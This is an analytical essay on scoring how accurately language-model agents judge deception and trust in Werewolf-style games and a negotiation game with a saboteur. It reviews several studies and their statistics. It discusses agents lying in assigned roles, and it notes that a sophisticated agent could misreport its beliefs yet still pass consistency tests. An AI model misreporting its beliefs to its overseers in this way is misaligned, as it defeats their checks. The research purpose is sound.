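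Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, met a similar problem in a tournament with questions about elections, wars and epidemics. Calculating Murphy's terms required a base rate for "alternative A", which was whichever answer came first on each question. They averaged the terms over many different ways of matching up the alternatives, so the result no longer depends on one arbitrary labelling, though "alternative A" still has no meaning.

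Using a separate base rate for each game prevents the false credit, but researchers still have to decide how to combine the results. They can average the Brier scores and the reference scores before dividing, or calculate a skill score for each game and average those. The table compares the two methods for the two games with base rates of 10% and 50%.

| Observer | One pooled base rate | Separate base rates, averaged before dividing | Average of the two skill scores |
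|---|---|---|---|
| No skill in either game | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Skill of 0.6 in the 50% game only | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Skill of 0.6 in the 10% game only | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Averaging before dividing gives more weight to the game with more uncertainty. Hamill and Juras prefer to analyse each group separately, or to average the skill scores if a single number is needed. They also recommend checking that base-rate forecasts get a skill of zero before scoring anything else.

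### When impostors are rare

Averaging skill scores also has a drawback, because a game with few impostors can produce an extreme score. Suppose an observer gives every target a suspicion 0.1 above the base rate. In any game, her Brier score is 0.01 higher than if she had given every target the base rate. Her skill score is −0.04 if half the targets are impostors, −0.11 if a tenth are, and −0.51 if only one in fifty is.

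Mason discusses Finley's tornado forecasts from the 1880s, a famous case of forecasting rare events. In Mason's slightly simplified figures, Finley made about 2,800 forecasts and predicted 100 tornadoes. There were 50, of which he had predicted 30. He made 90 errors, so treating his forecasts as probabilities of 0 and 1 gives a Brier score of 0.032. The base-rate forecast would have scored 0.0175, so Finley's skill was −0.83.

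His warnings were still informative, because a tornado followed 30% of them and fewer than 1% of his other forecasts. If he had stated those two frequencies as probabilities, his skill would have been about 0.17. An agent that accuses players with complete certainty in a large game could get a similarly bad score and still be worth listening to.

Skill is also harder to establish when impostors are rare. *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* (Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino, 2008) found that it takes a few hundred forecasts of an infrequent event to show that a forecaster has any skill. A simple example gives a similar figure. In a game with one impostor among ten targets, an observer gives her main suspect 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among the rest. Her skill in a single game is 0.69 if her suspect is guilty and −0.30 if not. If she is right half the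 time, five times the chance rate, her average skill is 0.20. It takes 25 games, or 250 forecasts, for that average to reach twice its standard error.

When the rules fix the number of impostors, the base rate is known. In a cooperative task, researchers often have to estimate it from the same answers they are scoring, which gives the reference forecast an unfair advantage. Suppose a peer is right 70% of the time, and an observer states 0.7 on each of 20 questions. Her expected score is 0.21. If the reference forecast is instead the share of those 20 answers that turned out to be right, its expected score is 0.1995, because it is fitted to chance variation in the answers. She therefore appears to do slightly worse than someone with no insight, even though she knows the true rate. Bradley and colleagues confirm that the skill score is biased when the reference is the base rate, whereas the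 Brier score itself is not.

### Which reference counts as no insight?

A small change in how a researcher defines the reference score can change whether an agent appears skilful. In eight-player Werewolf with two werewolves, a quarter of the players are werewolves, which gives a reference score of 0.1875. But a Villager doesn't judge herself, and two of the seven other players are werewolves, which gives 0.204. If she scores 0.19, her skill is slightly negative against 0.1875 and 0.07 against 0.204. The second reference is the right one for her because it covers only the players she was asked about.

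Some references are much easier to beat than others, even among those that ignore everything the players say. In a game with one impostor among five targets, an observer who accuses a random player with certainty scores 0.32 on average. An observer who scores 0.18 has a skill of 0.44 compared with this random accuser, 0.28 compared with someone who always says 0.5, and −0.125 compared with the base-rate forecast.

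Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, proved that no proper score that averages a separate penalty for each forecast can give all uninformed observers the same result. With the Brier score, for example, always stating p instead of the base rate r worsens the average score by (p − r)². If a score were the same for every constant forecast p, an observer who believed the probability was r would have no reason to state r over any other number. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best uninformed forecast, which for the Brier score is the base rate, provided it is known.

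A more demanding reference can be more informative. Siegert recommends comparing forecasts with whatever people would use if they didn't have the forecasts, and he thinks the average frequency is often a poor choice. His example is 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperatures, scored with a relative of the Brier score that works for quantities. I calculate from his figures that a skill score would fall from about 0.36 to 0.23 if the reference used the previous summer's temperature instead of the long-run pattern. In a game, a researcher could compare an observer's suspicions with the same observer's suspicions from the round before. That would measure how much the observer learned from the latest discussion rather than how much she knows.

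### Games with the same base rate

Even two games with the same number of players and impostors can differ in how much an observer can learn about who the impostors are. The base-rate forecast gives the score of an observer who learns nothing, but the best achievable score depends on the evidence available.

Some of the evidence players have is private. Suppose nobody dies on the first night of eight-player Werewolf because the Doctor protected the werewolves' target, and nobody has spoken yet. An ordinary Villager can expect a score of 0.204 at best. The Doctor can expect to reach 0.190 because he knows that the player he saved is innocent, assuming that werewolves don't attack each other. A Seer who checked a random player can reach 0.119 if she found a werewolf and 0.190 if she didn't, which averages to 0.170. A model that happens to play the Seer more often will therefore tend to have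 a better score, even if it doesn't judge people any better.

The amount of discussion also matters. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite Ao and colleagues' argument that if one team of agents has longer transcripts or more tools than another, its better result may come from the extra information rather than from better teamwork. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore kept the model, tools, prompt template and maximum answer length the same across their five arrangements. Similarly, a Werewolf observer who hears two rounds of speeches before each probe has more information than one who hears a single round.

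An observer's score also depends on how well her opponents lie. Suppose one of five targets is an impostor, who either contradicts himself or gives nothing away. If he contradicts himself and the observer notices, she scores 0. If he gives nothing away, she states the base rate of 20% for each target and scores 0.16. An observer who notices every contradiction therefore averages 0.04 if impostors contradict themselves in three games out of four, and 0.12 if they do so in one game out of four.

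This makes it risky to compare models that each play only against copies of themselves. Suppose an older model's impostors contradict themselves in 75% of games and its villagers notice two thirds of the contradictions, so they catch the impostor in half of the games. Their average Brier score is 0.08. A newer model's villagers notice 90% of contradictions, but its impostors make them in only 40% of games, so the villagers catch the impostor in 36% of games and average 0.102. The newer villagers are better at spotting lies but score worse because the impostors they face contradict themselves much less often. The base-rate forecast scores 0.16 for both models, so the skill score also ranks them in the wrong order.

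Hoessly shows the same limitation in simulations where half of all events happened. In one, the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and forecasts that were off by up to 0.2 had a median score of 0.179. In another, the true probabilities were mostly near one half, and perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.200. He therefore rejects the common advice that Brier scores are comparable whenever the events are equally frequent.

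For the same reason, Hoessly warns against dismissing a forecaster whose score is close to that of the base-rate forecast. If the evidence is weak, nobody can do much better. Even a forecaster who gives the true probabilities can do worse by chance. When Hoessly drew true probabilities uniformly between 0 and 0.2, forecasts equal to those probabilities lost to the base-rate forecast in 6% of samples of 300.

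A score of exactly 0 can be suspicious as well. Hoessly points out that in medicine it would require every prediction to be 0 or 1 and correct, which suggests an error more than a perfect model. Roles in a game are fixed, so a Seer who has checked enough players could legitimately reach 0. But if ordinary Villagers scored 0 before anyone had spoken, the researcher should check whether the program had leaked the roles into their prompts.

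### Role categories and the two-sided formula

Some published scores differ only because they were calculated with different formulas. Brier's original two-sided formula gives twice the one-sided score when there are two categories, but there is no fixed conversion when there are more.

In eight-player Werewolf, a Villager who knows only the rules must judge seven other players: two werewolves, three Villagers, the Seer and the Doctor. If she states the base rate for each role, her Brier score depends on which formula the researcher uses and how they group the roles.

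| What the researcher scores | Formula | Score with no insight |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf or not | One-sided | 0.204 |
| Werewolf or not | Two-sided | 0.408 |
| Each of the four roles | Two-sided | 0.694 |

The two-sided score of the base-rate forecast is one minus the sum of the squared base rates. Merkle and Hartman note that it can reach (M − 1)/M with M categories, which is 0.5 for two roles and 0.75 for four. A score of 0.45 would therefore be poor in a game with two roles but good in this game, which has four.

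The two-sided formula can also heavily penalize confusing two roles on the same side. If an observer assigns the Doctor probabilities of 0.8 for Villager, 0.1 for Doctor, 0.1 for Werewolf and 0 for Seer, her score over the four roles is 1.46 out of a maximum of 2. The one-sided score for her 0.1 probability that the Doctor is a werewolf is only 0.01.

Software can switch between the formulas without the researcher noticing. By default, scikit-learn's *brier_score_loss* halves the original score when there are two categories and leaves it unchanged when there are more. In the manual's example with four two-category predictions, the score is 0.0375 by default and 0.075 without the halving. A researcher who starts with "werewolf or not" and later asks about all four roles would use the same command but move from a scale that ends at 1 to one that ends at 2.

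## How accurate is the trust of language-model agents?

Most of the language models that Shindo and colleagues tested in SocialGrid in April 2026 judged their fellow players less accurately than someone who ignored the game would have. The six models were GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 70B, Qwen3 30B, Gemma 3 27B and Phi-4 Reasoning 14B. Five crewmates had to find two impostors, and at every vote each agent gave every other living player a trust score. When GPT-OSS-120B played the impostors, most of the crewmates' Brier scores were around 0.33. A crewmate who gave everybody a trust score of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and one who gave everybody the base rate would have scored 0.222 at the start of the game.

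Shindo and colleagues nonetheless call the agents' trust "barely above random", because they compare it with a random baseline of 0.33.

### Where a score of 0.33 could come from

The paper explains this baseline only for votes, where 33% is the chance that a random vote hits one of the two impostors among six other players. An agent that drew each trust score uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would also have an expected Brier score of 0.33, because its squared error would average 1/3 whether the target was an impostor or a crewmate. But a crewmate who trusted everybody completely would score 0.33 too, with an error of 1 on two of her six targets.

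Other figures in the paper look more like random numbers than complete trust. Over the whole tournament, the crewmates' average trust in impostors was 0.532, and 32.8% of those trust scores were 0.7 or higher. Random numbers between 0 and 1 average 0.5, and 30% of them are 0.7 or higher. The agents may have had reasons for their scores, but those reasons had little to do with who the impostors were. The average trust in fellow crewmates would show whether the agents trusted impostors any less, but the paper doesn't give it.

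Shindo and colleagues also measure how much trust changes during a game. If an observer judges a target at K votes, and T(t) is her trust at vote t, then

volatility = (1/(K − 1)) × the sum of |T(t + 1) − T(t)| over consecutive votes.

They treat volatility values around 0.33 as a sign of unstable judgement. Random trust scores would again produce this value, because two independent random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average. But low volatility isn't good in itself. An agent that always gives a trust score of 0.5 has a volatility of 0, while one that lowers its score from 0.67 to 0 after seeing a player commit a murder has a high volatility for a good reason. Large changes are a bad sign only if the Brier score doesn't improve with them.

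### Can a lack of evidence explain it?

Agents in SocialGrid see only what lies within four tiles of them. They can't discuss anything before a vote, because Shindo and colleagues wanted to test what agents infer from behaviour alone. The researchers sorted the agents' explanations for 64,184 crewmate votes by keyword. In 62.8% of them, the agent relied on weak cues such as "erratic" movement, and in 15.7% it said it had no real evidence. Only 12.5% mentioned stronger evidence, such as a kill. Votes that cited such evidence went to an impostor 48.2% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the votes without evidence.

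Weak evidence can explain a score close to the base-rate forecast's, but not a much worse one. A crewmate who has seen nothing has to claim knowledge she doesn't have to reach 0.33, for example by giving 0.95 to three of the six players at random and 0.3 to the other three.

The experiment doesn't show how well these models could do at their best. GPT-OSS-120B ran with low reasoning effort, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models ran with reasoning switched off. Shindo and colleagues warn that different prompts might give different results. They also say the impostors, who won about 93% of games, may have benefited from game settings such as how soon they could kill again.

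It is less clear whether the agents' votes were better than chance. Shindo and colleagues report the agents' average accuracy as 29.9%, 40.2% and 43.1% in different parts of their paper. The chance rate also rises during a game, from 33% to 40% once one crewmate is dead and to 50% once two are, but they use 33% throughout.

### Suspicion of single statements in WOLF

The agents in WOLF could talk to one another, but their probabilities were hardly better. In this December 2025 study, Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 eight-player games of Werewolf with a model they don't name. The listeners' suspicions of each statement had Brier scores of 0.26 to 0.29, depending on the role, when checked against the speakers' own labels.

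The agents were also poor at telling deceptive statements from honest ones. Agarwal and colleagues measure this with the ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive statement received more suspicion than a randomly chosen honest one. The agents scored 0.55 to 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

According to the paper's text, speakers labelled 69.4% of their statements deceptive. A listener who always answered with that base rate, 0.694, would have scored 0.694 × 0.306, or 0.212, and one who always answered 0.5 would have scored 0.25. The agents did worse than both. However, the paper gives conflicting figures for how often speakers deceived, and each produces a different base-rate score.

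| Figures in the WOLF paper | Deceptive statements | Base-rate score |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the text | 69.4% of 324 | 0.212 |
| Counts by speaker's role | 235 of 324 (72.5%) | 0.199 |
| Counts by type of deception | 284 of 710 (40.0%) | 0.240 |

The abstract gives a third total, 7,320 statements, and reports that werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns. In the counts by role, werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements (76%) deceptive. Whichever figures are right, the agents did worse than the base-rate forecast, because they scored 0.26 to 0.29 and that forecast scores no worse than 0.25 at any rate of deception.

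Underconfidence, which Agarwal and colleagues blame for the poor scores, explains only part of the error. Across the 324 statements, the average suspicion was about 0.52, which is 0.174 below the stated rate of deception, 0.694. Adding 0.174 to every suspicion would lower the Brier score by 0.174², or about 0.03, as long as none went above 1. A score of 0.28 would become 0.25, which is still worse than 0.212. The remaining error comes from suspicions that varied with little relation to the speakers' labels.

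The results by type of deception are even less encouraging. Average suspicion was 57.1% for statements that speakers labelled honest and 56.5% for deceptive ones. Outright fabrications drew less suspicion (51.7%) than honest statements.

Two of the paper's other results sound better than they are. When listeners called a statement deceptive, they were right about 72% of the time, but someone who called every statement deceptive would have been right 69.4% of the time. That person's overall accuracy would also have been 69.4%, compared with the listeners' 52%. (The paper's own counts of right and wrong answers imply 57%.)

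The listeners may have learned more about roles than about individual statements. Average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% at the end, while suspicion of Villagers stayed around 45%. It's hard to know how much weight to give this, because another table in the paper shows that the Villagers ended up less suspicious of werewolves (46.0%) than of the Doctor (51.7%) or the Seer (53.7%).

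### A good score that didn't come from the model

In July 2026, Gao and colleagues reported a much better Brier score, 0.160, for beliefs about roles in nine-player Werewolf. The score comes from 200 of the study's 1,080 games with the model deepseek-chat. In those 200, all agents saw a summary of their role probabilities. But the study's hand-written program calculated those probabilities, so deepseek-chat influenced the score only through the claims and votes that the program used as evidence.

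The average also includes the werewolves, who know their teammates. A simple example shows how much this matters. The game has three werewolves, so each of the six players on the village's side has three werewolves among eight targets. If those six know nothing beyond the rules, each can score 3/8 × 5/8, or 0.234. The werewolves can score 0. Suppose all nine players are still at the table, each judges the other eight, and every judgement counts equally. The average is then

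(6 × 0.234 + 3 × 0) / 9 = 0.156.

This is slightly better than the published 0.160, although nobody on the village's side has any idea who the werewolves are.

The real average departs from these assumptions because players die during the game, some players make more decisions than others, and the program didn't always give werewolves' teammates a probability of exactly 1. Readers can't calculate the villagers' real score from the published average, so 0.160 isn't evidence that the villagers' probabilities were good, though the example doesn't prove they were useless either. Gao and colleagues warn that pooling the two sides inflates their measures of belief.

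The figures for separation are more informative. Separation is the average werewolf probability given to real werewolves minus the average given to everyone else, so it is 0 for an observer who can't tell them apart and 1 for one who always can. It was 0.356 in the 200 games behind the Brier score, 0.043 in 150 other games where only the village's side had beliefs, and 0.803 in a further 150 where only the werewolves had them. Most of the separation in the first figure, which pools both sides, therefore came from the werewolves, who already knew which players were werewolves.

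A separation of 0.043 can't improve the Brier score by much. If the base rate is r and the separation is s, the best possible score is

r(1 − r)(1 − s)².

For a given gap between the average probabilities assigned to werewolves and to everyone else, the Brier score is lowest when every werewolf gets one probability and everyone else gets another, with the right overall average. At the starting base rate of 3/8, this minimum is 0.234 × 0.957², or 0.215, so the villagers' beliefs could have beaten the base-rate forecast by at most 0.02. The rules did better than chance at picking out werewolves, since the top suspect was a real werewolf 49.3% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a random choice. Gao and colleagues point out that giving players such similar probabilities may be a reasonable response to weak public evidence. If so, the villagers' beliefs were more sensible than the trust scores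 in SocialGrid, which varied widely without being informative.

### High confidence and middling confidence

Models sometimes spot deception well. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, June 2026) adapts WOLF's game for ten players: six Villagers, a Doctor, two Werewolves and a Jester. The Jester wins only if the others vote him out, so he tries to look guilty. In each of the 60 games reported, a single model (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 or Llama 3.3 70B) played every role.

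After each statement, listeners judged whether it was deceptive and said how confident they were. The table shows how often the speaker also labeled a statement deceptive when a listener did.

| Listener's confidence | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 24% | 33% | 39% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 53% | 50% | 62% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 97% | 90% | 94% |
| 0.95 or more | 100% | 99% | no cases |

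Mittal describes the confidence of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as well calibrated, which is fair for confidence above 0.85. Below that, all three models' stated confidence was much too high. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, was right half the time in the second range. If it had stated 0.775, the middle of that range, for every answer there, its Brier score for those answers would be 0.275² + 0.25, or 0.326, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 0.5.

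Answers in this overconfident range, from 0.70 to 0.85, made up 23% of GPT-4.1's accusations of deception, 37% of DeepSeek-V3.1's and 69% of Llama's. Karpov's Mafia agents were worse, since they were overconfident even when they claimed to be 80% to 99% sure. The table also leaves out every deceptive statement that listeners took for an honest one, so it can't be used to calculate a Brier score for all the listeners' judgements.

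Many of the mistakes were false suspicions of honest players. Villagers labelled at most 7% of their own statements deceptive, but listeners called 8% to 9% of them deceptive when the model was GPT-4.1, 15% to 23% with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 26% to 28% with Llama. Listeners made the opposite mistake with Werewolves, calling 82% to 94% of their statements deceptive, while Werewolves themselves labelled 91% to 100% deceptive.

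These listeners may have done so much better than WOLF's partly because they were better models, but their task was also easier. In WOLF, Villagers labelled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive, so recognising an honest player did little to help a listener predict how she would label her next remark. In Mittal's games, werewolves and the Jester labelled almost everything they said deceptive, while Villagers labelled almost nothing deceptive. A listener who had worked out which players were honest could therefore predict nearly every label. It may also have helped that speaker and listener were always the same model, and that the listeners included werewolves, who knew their partners.

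### One Jester can spoil a good score

In Mittal's games, listeners' suspicion was a good guide to who was being deceptive, but much less useful for identifying werewolves, because listeners suspected the Jester about as much. On the first day, their average suspicion was 0.70 for werewolves, 0.72 for the Jester, 0.45 for the Doctor and 0.31 for Villagers.

Take a Villager who gives each of the nine other players exactly the average suspicion for their role.

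| Outcome to predict | Her Brier score | Base-rate score | Her skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf or Jester | 0.105 | 0.222 | 0.53 |
| Werewolf | 0.153 | 0.173 | 0.11 |

A single target removes most of her advantage over the base-rate forecast. Real listeners varied around these averages, which would make both Brier scores worse.

Mittal also had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts of finished games and guess the players' roles. It identified Villagers 83.5% of the time but the Jester only 25.1%, about the same as random guessing among the four roles. Mittal concludes that the transcripts contain nothing that distinguishes the Jester from a werewolf. The result from a single judge can't establish that, but it suggests that the players' failure wasn't simple carelessness.

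### Why accusations mislead

A Brier score measures how wrong an observer is, but not what misled her. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues looked for a cause by measuring how accusations change beliefs. They tested 40 configurations of open-weight (downloadable) models with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, from the GLM, GPT-OSS, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Nemotron, Olmo, Phi and Qwen families. Each configuration rated the accuser and the accused before and after an accusation in the stored games.

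Before the accusations, the models rated wolves as more suspicious than villagers. On the study's seven-level scale of suspicion, the average gap was 0.80 levels for models with up to 4 billion parameters and about 1.3 levels for models with more than 10 billion.

An accusation made the models more suspicious of the accused player. The table gives the average change in levels, grouped by what the model thought of the accuser beforehand.

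| Earlier view of the accuser | Accuser is on the village's side | Accuser is a wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +0.94 | +0.96 |
| Neutral | +0.71 | +0.53 |
| Distrusted | +0.33 | +0.14 |

When a model trusted the accuser, it reacted in almost the same way whether or not the accuser was a wolf. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that models accept accusations from trusted players without considering that those players might be mistaken or lying. The similarity of the two numbers doesn't quite prove this, because a sensible observer who mistakenly trusted a wolf as much as another player would also react to both in much the same way.

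When a trusted village-side player accused someone, suspicion of the accused rose by 0.94 levels if the accusation was true and 0.96 if it was false. When the accuser was a trusted wolf, suspicion rose by 0.89 levels for true accusations and 0.97 for false ones. The models evidently got little help in judging an accusation from its substance or from how well it fitted the rest of the game.

Whether such a shift improves the Brier score depends on how often the accusers are right. Suppose the seven levels are evenly spaced probabilities, so that 0.96 levels is a change of 0.16, and an observer's suspicion of a player rises from 0.30 to 0.46. If the player is a wolf, the squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.29. If he is innocent, it rises from 0.09 to 0.21. The expected score improves only if the chance that he is a wolf is above 0.38, halfway between the old and new suspicions. In a seven-player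 game with two wolves, a villager who accuses someone at random is right one time in three, and a wolf who does so is right one time in six. Believing a trusted accuser this much therefore improves the expected score only if trusted accusers are right more often than random ones.

Accusing someone also made the accuser look more innocent. When players whom the models already trusted made an accusation, the models' ratings of them moved about another half a level towards the village's side, whether they were villagers (0.51) or wolves (0.52). A trusted wolf who accuses a villager can therefore make the models more suspicious of an innocent player and less suspicious of himself.

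Larger models were better at using distrust. When a wolf they already distrusted accused another player, models with at least 30 billion parameters became 0.47 levels more suspicious of the wolf and slightly less suspicious of the player it accused. But models with up to 4 billion parameters became 0.56 levels less suspicious of the wolf and 0.30 levels more suspicious of the accused player.

### Newer models

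Yang and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of six frontier models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models are much stronger than those in SocialGrid or *Triadic Werewolf*, and they were clearly better at finding wolves than the open-weight models with at least 30 billion parameters. Before the accusations, the frontier models rated wolves 2.01 levels higher than villagers, while the open-weight models rated them 1.31 levels higher.

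The study doesn't report Brier scores, but the formula for the best possible score gives a rough limit for this gap. The scale is six levels from end to end, so if the levels are evenly spaced probabilities, a gap of 2.01 levels is a separation of 0.335. If a third of the rated players were wolves, the best possible Brier score would be about 0.10. For the large open-weight models it would be about 0.14, and the base-rate forecast would score 0.22. The models' real scores would be worse than these limits because their ratings varied from one wolf to the next.

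Most accusations by wolves also backfired with the frontier models. After a wolf directly accused a player, these models became 0.50 levels more suspicious of the wolf and 0.13 levels less suspicious of the accused player. The 40 open-weight configurations had instead become 0.34 levels less suspicious of the wolf and 0.74 levels more suspicious of the accused player.

This improvement makes it risky to generalise from SocialGrid, where Shindo and colleagues found no sign that larger models judge other players better. Their largest model had 120 billion parameters, and their agents had no conversation to learn from. Frontier models might still do badly at inferring roles from movements on a map, even if they are good at reading an argument.

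Trusted wolves could still mislead the frontier models. An accusation by a trusted wolf raised suspicion of the accused by 0.81 levels, compared with 0.63 for a trusted village-side player. The difference may be noise, since Yang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for this group. It could also be a selection effect. These models are good at spotting wolves, so any they still trusted had probably been unusually convincing.

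## Do agents act on the trust they report?

A language model gives its trust score and its vote in separate answers, and the vote may not depend on the score. An agent might report a suspicion of 0.9 because a wary villager would typically say so, then choose its vote for other reasons. Its Brier score would still correctly measure the accuracy of the reported numbers, but it wouldn't help predict how the agent plays.

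Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that the probabilities an agent reports may not match how it acts, and propose two tests for this. Suppose an agent gives Ann and Ben a suspicion of 0.5 each, then always votes for whichever of them is the werewolf. Its Brier score is 0.25, although its votes show that it can tell them apart perfectly. If a reported probability sums up what an agent knows, knowing its decision as well should not help predict the truth. The first test is therefore whether adding the decision improves a prediction based on the reported probability. The second is whether the agent's choices shift in the right direction as its reported probability rises.

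They tried this on four medical tasks with DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5, asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information missing from the probabilities, though usually not much. Adding the decision reduced the squared error of the prediction by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. Decisions clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations and in the wrong direction in one.

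Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated agent could pass both tests while misreporting its beliefs. A werewolf who reports false suspicions and votes to match them would look consistent.

### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number per case can explain all of a model's answers about that case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who may have kidney disease, social science experiments with unknown results, and Werewolf. In a Werewolf case, the model reads what one player on the village's side could see and answers 16 separate questions about a target:

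- Three ask how likely the target is to be a werewolf, as a number, on a five-point scale and as a choice between ranges.
- One asks whether the model would vote to eliminate the target if this were the last vote of the game.
- Four tell it to vote against the target if the probability is above a stated threshold.
- Four offer a bet that the target is a werewolf.
- Four state how much worse it is to miss a werewolf than to accuse an innocent player.

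The last twelve are grouped into matching sets. For example, a model that maximizes its average score should make the same decision under a threshold of one third as it would when offered a bet that wins two points or loses one.

Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has one hidden belief, z, about each case. Its reported probability varies around z, and its probability P of saying yes to a decision question follows

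log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β log(z / (1 − z)), with β above 0.

Each question has its own α and β. Together they determine the threshold, the belief at which the model answers yes half the time. β also determines how sharply the rate of yes answers changes near the threshold. If α is 0, the threshold is 0.5, and a model with a belief of 0.6 answers yes 69% of the time if β is 2 and 98% of the time if β is 10.

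Smolin and Wilder estimated these values from some of the cases and tested them on new ones. They worked out z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then worked out z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much poorer. Allowing a second hidden number made almost no difference.

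The reported probability was a good measure of the hidden belief. For the best models, it gave over 90% of the improvement over chance that Smolin and Wilder got when they predicted decisions from all the other answers. A Brier score for such a model therefore evaluates a probability that also predicts the model's decisions.

A model can rank cases correctly without acting on the exact number it reports. For example, it might report a 60% chance that a player is a werewolf, refuse a bet that is worth taking above 33%, and still be more willing to bet on likelier werewolves. Weaker models showed this mismatch, and often needed a higher belief to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent threshold. The strongest model examined, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to following the thresholds in its instructions.

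The Werewolf votes were also hypothetical. The model had no allies to persuade and no game to win, so the results show a link between belief and decision under simpler conditions than a real vote. The link also doesn't show that the beliefs are accurate, because an agent can be certain that an innocent player is a werewolf and consistently act on that belief.

### The same model can hold different beliefs

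A model's belief about a case may depend on how it reasoned about it. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning. Decisions were usually easier to predict from probabilities that followed the same reasoning as the decision.

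This is a problem for probes that use a copy of the agent, as Karpov's do. The copy may reach a suspicion of 0.7 while the agent in the game reaches 0.4 and votes accordingly. Even if both answers are sincere, the Brier score of the copy's answer would be a poor guide to that vote.

There is some evidence that confidence causes behaviour as well as predicting it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal activity to change its confidence, and this changed how often it declined to answer a question. However, this was confidence in its own answers, not trust in other agents. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found that models' actions often didn't match the confidence they had stated. The stronger models in Smolin and Wilder's study may be more consistent, although the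 tasks also differed.

### Agents that find the saboteur and still fail

Even when agents act on their trust, they may do so badly. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury et al., 2026) introduces TASMAN, a game in which the same five agents negotiate 20 projects in a row. Each project has five open issues, such as budget and location, with four options per issue. The agents take turns proposing a complete deal, which passes if at least four of the five accept it, counting the proposer. If no deal passes within 15 rounds, the negotiation fails.

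One agent secretly wants every negotiation to fail. The other four are honest, but one or two of them are "hard bargainers" who hold out for more than their minimum. Every project has at least seven deals that meet all four honest agents' minimums, and the honest agents can pass any of these without the saboteur.

After each negotiation, every agent updates a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others. It doesn't see earlier transcripts, so these scores are its only record of how the others behaved. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of producing them. In the first, the agent counted good and bad behaviour, and a program turned the counts into a score using a version of Jøsang and Ismail's beta formula. In the second, the agent followed a fixed rubric, and in the third it chose its own criteria. The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. With two hard bargainers,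 honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth negotiation.

Simply showing agents their scores didn't significantly increase agreement. Grok did better when the prompt also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes. The table shows Grok's results with one hard bargainer, when agents chose their own criteria for trust.

| What the honest agents received | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
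|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Their own scores | 45.0% |
| Advice, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Advice, with random scores | 55.5% |
| Advice, with scores from the games without advice | 61.5% |
| Advice, with their own scores | 68.5% |

The largest improvement over having no trust scores in the main results is 23 percentage points, the difference between the first and last rows. The advice alone can't explain it, because agents given the same advice but a score of 0.5 for everybody did much worse. The scores have to contain information about who the saboteur is.

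### The trust–agreement gap

Sarker and colleagues define the trust–agreement gap as

the highest agreement rate the model could reach with the same trust scores − its actual agreement rate.

The highest rate is the best that any instruction for using the scores could achieve. Nobody can try every instruction, but if one raises the rate, the gap is at least as large as that increase. The researchers therefore replayed scores from the games without advice. In the table, the same scores led to deals in 45.0% of negotiations without advice and 61.5% with it, so the gap is at least 16.5 percentage points. Better use of the scores would have avoided at least 30% of the negotiations that failed without advice.

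The same calculation gives 28.0 points for the rubric and 30.5 for the beta formula. The beta figure is slightly inflated because agents with beta scores and no advice reached a deal only 35.5% of the time, ten points less often than agents with no scores, so some of the improvement only made up for that shortfall. With two hard bargainers, the estimates were 3.5 to 8.0 points and could be due to chance.

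A better Brier score wouldn't necessarily close the gap. We can roughly estimate Brier scores by taking the average trust scores with two hard bargainers and treating each as the probability that an agent is honest. Without advice, Gemini gave the saboteur about 0.20 and the honest agents 0.68, for a Brier score of about 0.09. Grok gave them 0.62 and 0.87, for about 0.11. The base-rate forecast would score 0.19. The agents' real scores would be somewhat worse than these estimates because individual answers varied. Gemini was the better judge, yet its deal rate stayed at 47.0% when trust scores were added, and when advice was added as well. Adding both raised Grok's rate from 41.5% to 53.5%.

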